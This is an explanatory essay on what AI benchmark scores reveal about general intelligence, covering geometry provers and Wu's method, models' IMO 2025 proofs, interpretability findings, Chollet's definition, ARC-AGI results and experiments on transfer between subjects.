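The third premise rests on intuition, and Block supports it with a comparison. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but the intelligence belongs to the person at the other end. The look-up machine similarly passes on the intelligence of the people who wrote the conversations, with a delay.

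One could object that every program passes on its programmers' intelligence in this way. Block answers that a machine with general means of working things out would produce replies its programmers had never thought of, and the intelligence in those replies would be the machine's own. By that standard, a prover based on Wu's method is very different from the table. Nobody supplied the proofs that Chou's program found, and Wang's program helped discover new theorems. This may not be enough for intelligence, but premise 3 is much less obvious for such a program than for the table.

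The best-known reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. If the questioner has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10^81 possible sequences after 27 turns, about ten times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. An hour of typing allows many more than 27 turns.

Block answered that this doesn't matter to his argument, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for every machine we can coherently describe, including those too large to build. That seems right, but people who use tests usually want to know what a good result shows about the machine in front of them. If no table of the required size can exist, a machine that holds long, unscripted conversations isn't using one. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this point in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), arguing that a machine with a realistic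 amount of memory must hold its ability in a far more compact form than a list. So Block can be right about what intelligence is while his critics are also right that a long enough conversation is good evidence of it.

The critics' reply does not apply to a fixed benchmark. A table of 30 proofs fits in a small file and would get full marks on IMO-AG-30. The table would be too large to build only if the test's questions were open-ended or new.

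A program's compactness is limited evidence of intelligence. Wu's method is about as far from a lookup table as a program can be, yet it works only on equations. Showing that a system doesn't use a lookup table rules out the worst explanation of a good score, but the system may still be using a narrow method.

### Inventing, choosing, translating and running

Block's two-way radio raises the question of who did the work. Solving a problem by a mechanical method involves four tasks: inventing the method, deciding that it suits the problem, translating the problem into the form the method requires, and running it. The same person or machine need not do all four.

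| Solver | Invented the method | Chose it for the problem | Translated the problem | Ran the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu in 1978 | Wu | Wu | Wu | Wu, by hand |
| JGEX running Wu's method | Wu | Sinha and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues, then JGEX | JGEX |
| A student who sets up coordinates | Fermat and Descartes | The student | The student | The student |
| MechGeo | Buchberger | A language model, within a system people designed | Language models | A computer algebra program |

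Wu did everything, though with help from older algebra. JGEX did only the last part and some of the third, since a person enters the figure and JGEX turns it into equations. The student did everything except invent the method.

Even if the student's calculation matched JGEX's line by line, it would be reasonable to expect more of the student on the next problem. If that problem were about prime numbers, the student would drop the coordinates and try something else, but JGEX would have no way to represent it. The skills that carry over to other tasks are mostly choosing a method and translating the problem into a form the method can use, and the calculation shows neither. The two very different scores for Wu's method on IMO-AG-30 suggest that translation also takes more skill than it seems to.

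A single success is weak evidence that a solver can choose a suitable method. A solver that sets up coordinates for every geometry problem is following a fixed policy, which takes no judgement. To find out whether it can choose, a tester would have to mix problems that suit the method with similar-looking ones that don't, and see whether the solver uses the method only on the first kind. Testing whether a solver can invent a method is even harder, because a method that is new to the tester may already be in the training data.

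Machines have quickly taken over more of the work of solving a problem. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis note in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025) that people still had to prepare the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand for Google DeepMind's systems. Chervonyi and colleagues reported progress on getting AlphaGeometry2 to read problems in ordinary language. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Deep Think, a general-purpose model, took the exam under the same conditions as the contestants. General-purpose models now read the problem, choose an approach and carry it out, so questions about how the approach was chosen are now questions about the model.

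### Problem 2 of 2025

The geometry problem from that year is a good test case because several general-purpose models solved it and didn't all use the same method.

Two circles cross at A and B. The smaller has centre M and the larger centre N. The line MN meets the smaller circle at C and the larger one at D, with C, M, N and D in that order. P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the smaller circle again at E and the larger one again at F. H is the point where the altitudes of triangle PMN meet. The problem is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP touches the circle through B, E and F.

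For example, if A is (0, 12), M is (−5, 0) and N is (9, 0), the radii are 13 and 15. Then B = (0, −12), C = (−18, 0), D = (24, 0), P = (3, −12) and H = (3, −4). The line AP has slope −8 and meets the smaller circle again at E = (2.8, −10.4) and the larger one at F, roughly (3.23, −13.85). The line through H with slope −8 touches the circle through B, E and F at (4, −12).

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) contains Deep Think's proof, which finds this point geometrically.

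- M is as far from A as from C, and so is P. The line PM therefore bisects the angle AMC, which is an outside angle of triangle AMN. The same argument works at N. A point on two outside bisectors of a triangle also lies on the inside bisector from the third corner, so AP bisects the angle MAN.
- Add a point V that makes AMVN a parallelogram. A calculation with cosines shows that V is equally far from E and F, and that the distance is the difference between the two radii. (In the example, V is (4, −12) and the distance is 2.)
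- The angles EBF and EVF add up to 180°. Since B and V are on opposite sides of AP, V lies on the circle through B, E and F.
- A short calculation with vectors shows that VH is parallel to AP. Because V is on the circle and equally far from E and F, the tangent at V is also parallel to AP. So VH is the tangent.

Marcus and Davis describe Deep Think's proof as the kind of "Euclid-style answer" that the problem's setters had in mind. That is only partly right, because the proof is mostly synthetic but uses some calculation where that was convenient. Its important extra point also appears in Evan Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025), which calls it T and reaches it through a different parallelogram and a lot of angle chasing. But the central step in Deep Think's proof is trigonometric, and the proof uses coordinates to check that B and V are on opposite sides of AP.

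OpenAI's experimental model solved the problem quite differently. Marcus and Davis report that it turned the whole problem into algebraic constraints and then worked through more than 300 lines of algebra.

Three other models also used coordinates. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 write solutions, look for errors, and revise until a solution passed five checks in a row. They switched off web search, code and all other tools, so the models had to do the algebra themselves in text.

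Gemini 2.5 Pro put the line MN on the horizontal axis and AB on the vertical one. A line touches a circle if its distance from the centre equals the radius. The proof squares that condition, clears the denominator, and shows that both sides equal (rR/a)², where r and R are the radii and a is half the length of AB. In the example, rR/a is 13 × 15 / 12 = 16.25. The proof also uses geometry to avoid some calculation. P and N are each equally far from A and D, so PN is perpendicular to AD, which gives the slope of an altitude. Grok-4's proof relies on several long expansions and gives mainly their results.

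GPT-5's proof ends with an identity that holds for any two vectors. If AP is perpendicular to MN, then E, F and B are the same point and there is no triangle BEF. GPT-5 excludes this case because the problem mentions the triangle, so the triangle must exist. That is legitimate but unnecessary, because the case cannot occur. AP bisects the angle MAN, so it can be perpendicular to MN only if the radii AM and AN are equal, and they differ in this problem. Deep Think's proof includes this argument, in two sentences. GPT-5's algebra produced a correct side condition, much as Wu's method does, but its proof never connects that condition with the figure.

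### Who chose the coordinates

In their first runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Huang and Yang told the model to use analytic geometry, which means working with coordinates. Marcus and Davis called such hints problem-specific and thought they made the result less clear-cut. Huang and Yang thought the hint was too general to give any insight into the problem and only reduced the amount of searching. They later removed the hint, changed nothing else, and got a proof with more computation. The proofs above all come from runs without the hint.

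With the hint, the model only had to translate the problem and run the method that people had chosen, but without it, the model also had to choose the method. The experiment is therefore a rare direct test of whether the model can make that choice, and it passed. Huang and Yang don't say how much extra computing this took, though, so it is hard to tell whether the model chose easily or after many failed attempts. The choice also wasn't demanding, because coordinates are one of the first things any trained contestant would consider.

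Marcus and Davis conclude from the different styles that OpenAI's long algebraic answer "may reflect a limit" in the model's understanding. This is plausible, since a solver can set up coordinates without any insight into the figure. But there are at least two other explanations.

Coordinates were a sensible choice, since a solver that is fast and accurate at algebra has little reason to look for V. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls the problem a "total grind" for people, and the AI systems ground through it too. Deep Think's style may also owe something to its preparation. Google DeepMind gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on Olympiad problems. A model could learn from such material how a geometry proof usually looks, even if it understands figures no better than a model that calculates.

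One could distinguish between these explanations by asking each model for a synthetic proof of the same problem. If OpenAI's model could produce one, its use of algebra was a preference. If it failed repeatedly, there would be much stronger reason to suspect that it can't write such a proof.

Problem 1 from the same exam gives better evidence that a method can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the score. It concerns n lines that cover a triangular grid of points. For people, the main idea is that if n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, so the step can be repeated until n is 3. Chen explains the removal in one sentence. Deep Think's proof counts the vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines separately, shifts the coordinates, and checks that the remaining points match a smaller grid. Epoch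 AI found OpenAI's argument logically similar, and suggests that both models lack spatial intuition and worked around this with algebra, perhaps because they had more time to think.

Both solutions deserved the full marks they got. A valid proof in any style is enough to show that a theorem is true, but the workaround also helps predict what the model will do next. If Epoch AI is right, these models should do worse on problems that are easy to picture but hard to put into symbols, and their total marks on this exam don't show this weakness.

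### Human-like and general are different things

Marcus and Davis treat a more human-looking proof as a sign of better understanding. Sinha and colleagues reject the assumption behind this judgement, and end their paper on Wu's method by calling similarity to human reasoning and generality of intelligence "distinct concepts", each with its own merits. They expect algebraic methods to be useful well outside geometry, for instance in verifying compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions.

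Among the methods geometry provers use, Gröbner bases look less human than rules about angles but are useful in far more subjects. A method's resemblance to human reasoning is therefore different from its generality, and neither guarantees the other.

Solving problems the way people do might still be evidence of generality. Among people, skill at Olympiad geometry tends to go with skill at other kinds of mathematics. If a machine solved the problems in the same way, we could reasonably expect some of the same pattern, but if its method were completely different, we could infer very little about its other abilities from what we know about people. This is probably the best reason to care whether a method is human-like, and the distinction Sinha and colleagues draw doesn't refute it.

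But the argument holds only if the processes are similar, and a finished proof doesn't show how it was found. HAGeo's random version, for example, adds points at random and still produces ordinary synthetic proofs. Deep Think's proof introduces V with the words "Let V be the point", which doesn't show whether the model chose V immediately or discarded a hundred other points first. Human proofs leave out the same information, but we know from other evidence roughly how people search.

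Siddharth Bhat, who worked on the Wu paper, compares Olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, with little room for variation. If he is right, even a system that solved these problems exactly as a person does would show only a little about how it handles messier tasks.

### What researchers find inside trained networks

If the finished proof doesn't show how a model works, interpretability researchers can examine the model's internal activity. They record this activity while the model works on a task, then change parts of it to see how the output changes. They have recovered the model's whole procedure for a few small tasks.

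The best-known example is from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This is like telling the time on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training set contained about 30% of the possible sums. The network first memorised these and failed on the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right.

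By then the network had learned a real algorithm. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock, and uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. Numbers next to the correct sum would score almost as well on a single clock, so the network adds the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds, since only the correct sum scores highly on all of them.

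This network went from something like Block's table to a method valid for every pair of numbers, while its score on the training sums stayed perfect. Testing it on sums it hadn't trained on was enough to detect the change, as Turing would have hoped, but not to identify the method it had learned. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks can learn a different procedure for the same task and also do very well on it.

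In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they examined do ordinary arithmetic using many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than a single procedure. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, and another might favour answers that end in 8. Enough of these neurons together usually pick out the correct answer, 158, although none of them computes it alone.

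Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied some of the same models and found that the models represent numbers on a spiral and add them with a version of the clock method. The two accounts may be compatible, since neurons that respond to ranges and last digits could be the parts from which a model builds a rough clock. But researchers can evidently describe the workings of the same model either as an algorithm or as a collection of tricks. There may therefore be no single answer to which method a trained network used, although there is one for JGEX.

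*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar work on multi-step reasoning, which provides mixed evidence. A small network that learned to find paths through a tree works backwards from the goal, climbing one level in each of its layers, and follows several branches at once. Gelernter's 1959 program used recognisably the same strategy, but the network learned it without being programmed to use it. When a question needs two facts, such as the capital of the country where a certain tower stands, language models often work out the country in their earlier layers and use it in later ones.

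Models often skip the intermediate step. Some link the tower directly to the capital and never represent the country. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues describe, removing such direct links reduced performance by a factor of nearly three. In another, models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations such as subtraction as if the order of the numbers made no difference. This worked on problems that followed a fixed template but failed when the researchers shuffled the statements. Some evidence suggests that training can replace these shortcuts. One group found that models first guessed by surface plausibility but, after further training, looked up the intermediate facts in sequence.

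All of these tasks are far smaller than an Olympiad proof, but one result bears directly on Problem 2. A network has a fixed number of layers, and Pan and colleagues report theory and experiments showing that this limits how many successive steps it can carry out internally. For longer calculations, the model has to write out text and read it back. Huang and Yang observed that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used its full allowance of 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) on its first attempt at a problem.

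The pages of algebra in a coordinate proof are probably a fair guide to how the model carried out the method, because it could hardly have done that much algebra without writing it out. But the decision to use coordinates is short enough to happen inside the network and leave no trace in the text, so a model's written work is weaker evidence of how it chose the method.

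## What generality is and how transfer is measured

Giving a system other tasks is a more direct way to find out what else it can do. Researchers call it transfer when a system succeeds on tasks that differ from those its developers built or trained it for. How much transfer would make a system general depends on the definition of "general", and people who argue about AI use at least three.

### Breadth

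In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define general intelligence by the range of things a system can do. They require a system to be able to do "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can, and conclude that current language models qualify.

Chen and colleagues don't rely on any single test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and doctorate-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think the best models have reached the lower two levels.

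A program that runs Wu's method might earn a little of the credit for olympiad problems, but it can't hold a conversation. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary's example of a pocket calculator, which calculates better than any person but has no general intelligence. By this definition, a geometry score is one of many pieces of evidence for general intelligence. If a mechanical method can produce the score, only that piece of evidence is lost.

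The usual complaint is that the definition ignores how a system works. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeats the objection about a giant look-up table and adds an analogy. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Chen and colleagues make Turing's point that we can't look inside other people's heads either. Maudlin replies that with people we already know a good deal about where the behaviour comes from. For the same reason, we can infer more from a geometry score about a student than about JGEX. Maudlin's reply is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine, but it doesn't show that no amount would be enough.

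In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence has historically meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on well-known benchmarks is poor evidence of it. They also discount models' proofs of open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques. That view has become much harder to defend as the proofs have become more difficult. But their main objection doesn't depend on it, because success on any number of tasks leaves open how a system would do on a task that nobody prepared it for.

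### A common factor

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others that seem unrelated. He suggested that a single general factor, which psychologists call g, influences all the scores. By this definition, the more g a system has, the more general it is.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness. But this would not show that a fit person can cope with every environment, including the surface of Venus. The factor is real, but it covers only the kinds of activity in the tests.

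A factor of this type describes differences within a group, so a program on its own doesn't have one. But adding a program to a group can change what the tests measure. Suppose four general-purpose models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a geometry test and get the same scores on a law test. The correlation between the tests is 1, so a geometry score predicts a law score perfectly. If we add a program that runs Wu's method and scores 90 on geometry and 0 on law, the correlation drops to 0.11. Geometry was a good indicator of wider ability only while everyone who took the test did about equally well on both tests.

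### Efficiency in learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. He thinks the range of tasks a system can do and its scores on them are both the wrong things to measure. By his definition, if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they had no information about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

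Systems being compared must have equal built-in knowledge and equal practice, because developers can use either to increase a system's skill. Chollet's example is a program that stores a good response to every situation it has seen and handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar stored one. With enough examples, this program could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything unlike its examples.

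By this measure a program that runs Wu's method scores nothing, because it never learns anything. Chollet would not agree that it generalises from one theorem to the next, either. He says that a sorting algorithm proved correct doesn't "generalize" to all lists of numbers, since there was never any doubt that it would work on them. On this view, Chou's 512 theorems would count as one achievement by Wu, not 512 by the prover. When an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet considers the program "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof.

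This goes a bit far, because nobody knew in advance which new theorems Wang's prover would help to find, and knowing that a procedure is correct is very different from knowing its results. But Chollet wants to predict how a system will handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. For that purpose he is right to give the prover no credit, because everything it can do was settled when somebody wrote it.

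Chollet's account also explains why a person's test result is such good evidence of general ability. No one is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that could also be used to learn other things. The same is true of Olympiad geometry. A machine may have acquired either skill without using such abilities.

Chen and colleagues disagree with him. They argue that slow learning doesn't mean less intelligence, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. The two do play chess equally well, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, the fast learner would probably do better. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes a sensible middle position, that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but probably isn't all there is to it.

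### Where Chollet's tests stand

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, every row of a 3 × 3 grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. The tasks need no language or school knowledge, and each has its own rule.

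Models now score close to the maximum on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a yearly competition on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to find out what to do by trying things.

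Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for its provider's own system. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with such an adapter.

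GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but did badly on these puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to memory. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other compressed the history when it got long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also look bad at learning new games. So the higher score seems a fairer measure of what the model can do, as long as the adapter supplies only memory and no hints about the games.

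By Chollet's definition, even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI isn't enough to establish high intelligence, because the score doesn't control for practice. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task and calls this a key measure of efficiency, but the cost of solving a task doesn't measure how much experience a system needed to become good at that type of task. Developers have trained several models on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and researchers have written programs that generate unlimited fresh examples of those tasks. Chollet warned in 2019 that this kind of supply makes a test easy to game. The hidden tasks have different rules, so such practice can't give away the answers, but it can make that type of task familiar. Success is then weaker evidence of how the system would learn something of a different kind.

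### Asking for the same rule in other ways

One way to measure transfer is to keep the problem and change what the solver has to do with it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did this with the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Their idea is close to Turing's oral examination. Somebody who has really understood the rule about grey cells should be able to use it in more than one way, so they gave models the same examples and asked for five other things:

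- Write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
- Look at five new pairs of grids and judge which ones follow the rule.
- Make up a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much.
- Given only an answer grid, find a starting grid that would lead to it.

The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from earlier in 2026. These three solved between 84% and 89% of the tasks on the ordinary version of the test. The models got all five of the other questions right on only 21% to 58% of tasks, 25 to 52 percentage points below their own ordinary scores. Their ranking also changed, as Kimi K2.5 was the weakest on the ordinary test, with 63.4%, but not on the five questions. On 50 new tasks that Beger and colleagues wrote, the models got all five questions right only 1% to 8% of the time.

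These drops look worse than they are. A model that got each type of question right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right on only 59% of tasks (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Beger and colleagues therefore calculate this kind of baseline for every model. Chance also affects which tasks a model passes. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Most of the models also had little time to reason. Nobody gave the five questions to a group of ordinary people, so we don't know how far a human score would fall.

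More tellingly, models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly. A model would write a working program for the rule and then accept a pair of grids that the program would reject. Each question came in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have got it wrong the second time. Even so, this is different from having the rule as a reusable skill, and the ordinary score does not reveal the difference.

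### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Altered questions test a finished model, but to see whether learning one subject improves another, researchers have to change the training and compare the model before and after. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. The models differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell why, so they trained their own.

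They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts and gets a reward when the final answer is right.

Both methods raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 13.0% to 52.0% with imitation and to 55.7% with rewards. Outside mathematics, rewards raised the score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6% and left the score for following instructions at about 70%, while imitation lowered these scores to 21.9% and 42.3%. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well and that imitation often makes a model lose other abilities.

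The second half of that claim is solid, but they probably overestimate how much the rewards helped. Their transfer index divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The reward-trained model gets about 80%, mainly because its score on one planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same untrained model the same test, and it scored 54.3%. With that starting score, the index would be about 14%. This is a rough estimate because the two groups ran their tests differently. But since the untrained model did well in one set-up and badly in the other, its low score was probably due to trouble with the answer format.

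Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 with the same set of mathematics problems and two starting models. The table gives some of the models' scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
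| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the Qwen model improved on eight and got worse on six, while Google's Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Cheng and colleagues infer that success in the training subject doesn't reliably predict results in other subjects. But Gemma is a weak test of this because it hardly improved at mathematics and so had little to transfer. The Qwen results are more informative, and they include real gains in programming, science and planning as well as real losses.

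Their explanation is that training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the solutions after training used a strategy that the model hadn't used in its 16 attempts at that question before training, though it might have with more attempts. By this explanation, programming improves when training on mathematics rewards a strategy that also works in programming, and the model gets worse at tasks that need a strategy this training doesn't reward, because it uses that strategy less often.

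Transfer can also go from other tasks to mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a small model that was given additional training only on logic puzzles. Given 32 attempts at each problem in a very hard mathematics set, the model solved 16% of the problems at least once before that training and 36% afterwards. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that training on artificial tasks mainly helps a model choose a better approach to mathematics problems. Carrying out the approach still takes practice in mathematics. This fits the earlier comparison between JGEX and a student who chooses to set up coordinates.

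### How far from the training problems

Other experiments use only mathematics problems and vary how much the test problems differ from the training problems. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained another small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it at three levels of difference.

The tests most similar to the training problems were harder versions of them, and training improved accuracy on these unevenly. On logic puzzles that the untrained model solved 30% of the time, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty but only 8 on harder problems.

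The next test used problems that combine two skills the model had practised separately. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training on the separate skills did not improve performance on this type of problem, and improved it little on most of the other combinations.

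The problems furthest from the training set looked familiar, but the tactic the model had practised no longer worked on them. The trained model's accuracy stayed close to zero in most of these cases. In one case, about the rank of a matrix, the model solved 70% of the unusual problems before training. Training on the usual problems taught it to apply a tactic where it didn't fit, and its accuracy on the unusual ones fell by 30 percentage points.

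Sun and colleagues see these as limits on mathematical creativity, but a mechanical method can pass at least part of the test. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by repeated division, and it works the same way on polynomials, using the kind of long division found in Wu's method. Any computer algebra program will produce x² + 1 at once. So a solver may pass even a test of combining skills without having combined any.

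The model was also very small by current standards, and it practiced on only 1,000 problems. Cheng and colleagues included OMEGA among their tests, and their larger Qwen model's score on it rose from 11.4% to 17.7% after training on 48,000 mathematics problems. When they added 5,000 programming problems to the training, the score reached 25.1%. The same addition raised the AIME score from 33.1% to 46.2%. This is quite good evidence of transfer from programming to mathematics, although they tried it with only one starting model.

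### Do scores on different tests go together?

Nobody outside the large companies can run such training experiments on the strongest models. Outsiders can instead use Spearman's method, which here means collecting the scores of many models on many tests and checking whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed about 100 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97%. Ilić and Gignac also found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024).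 Epoch AI did a similar analysis of stronger models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), and the largest factor was again general capability. The second largest mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others, because the Claude models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

Even when a general factor accounts for 80% of the variation in models' scores, a model that is excellent overall can be mediocre at something in particular. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the part that the factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation of about 9 points.

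A more serious problem is that the correlations might not come from one underlying ability. Companies all want their models to do well at mathematics, programming, science and law, so they collect training material for all of these subjects at once. Suppose skill in mathematics and skill in law are unrelated, but companies improve both every year. Models from four successive years could then score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on tests of both subjects, giving a perfect correlation without any transfer. The same problem arises in psychological research on people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's can appear without any general factor if each test draws on many small independent abilities and the tests share some of them.

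Some evidence supports this explanation for language models. The Claude factor is easiest to understand as the result of a company's priorities. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were much better at optimisation and combinatorics than at algebraic geometry, and he suspected that experts at OpenAI had produced a lot of training material in optimisation. Litt said that some of this was only an impression, and the models he described are now out of date. But if a gap between two branches of mathematics depends on who prepared the training material, the general factor may also partly depend on who prepared it.

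Training can also raise a test score without raising the ability the test is named for. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Models' scores on it have climbed from slightly above chance to over 90%, so it would correlate well with almost any other benchmark. But its questions follow templates, and for some types, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the answer. A random forest, a simple statistical model that does no causal reasoning, reached 87% after training on superficial features of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the description of what causes what lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on a similar test called CounterBench.

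Clarke and colleagues think the models probably picked up the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The small drop doesn't prove this, because a sensible person who didn't get the causal description would also guess from the two probabilities. The failure on CounterBench is harder to explain any other way.

Shared training targets probably don't explain everything, though. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the general factor rises steadily with the amount of computation used in training. Most of their models had learned to predict ordinary text but had not yet been trained for particular tests, and it is hard to see how a company could target eight different abilities just by making the same model larger. Training experiments also found that practice in mathematics alone improved programming, which should not happen if the two shared no ability.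 But the same practice made results on several other tests worse, so there is probably more than one ability involved. The most likely explanation is that many tasks share some skills, while companies happen to improve many other skills at the same time.

A correlation that comes from developers targeting the same skills can still help predict how the next general-purpose model will do at law from how well it does at mathematics, because its developers will almost certainly have worked on both. It doesn't help predict how the model will do at something they haven't worked on, or anything about a geometry program. Finding out how far a shared ability extends requires tests that developers have not had time to target.

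### Uneven and broad at the same time

The 50 tasks that Beger and colleagues wrote themselves are a test of this kind, and the models rarely answered all five questions about a task correctly. They also showed weaknesses on the public tasks. On one, for example, GPT-5.4 produced the correct grid but got all five other questions about the same rule wrong. We expect a person who can apply a rule to a new case to recognise a case that breaks it, so a test for people seldom needs to include both kinds of question.

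Quattrociocchi and colleagues give an example outside puzzles, an experiment published in 2025 in which people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. Their final verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, while the models tended to give confident verdicts, even when the uncertainty was stated in the material itself. Counting only matching verdicts would not have revealed this difference. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at withholding confident verdicts in such cases.

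Some apparent gaps in ability come from the test set-up rather than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on small puzzle games looked very strange, because the model had worked on the cycle double cover conjecture and, according to OpenAI, had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. The scores tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning. A tester who had stopped at the first result would have badly underestimated the model's ability to learn new games.

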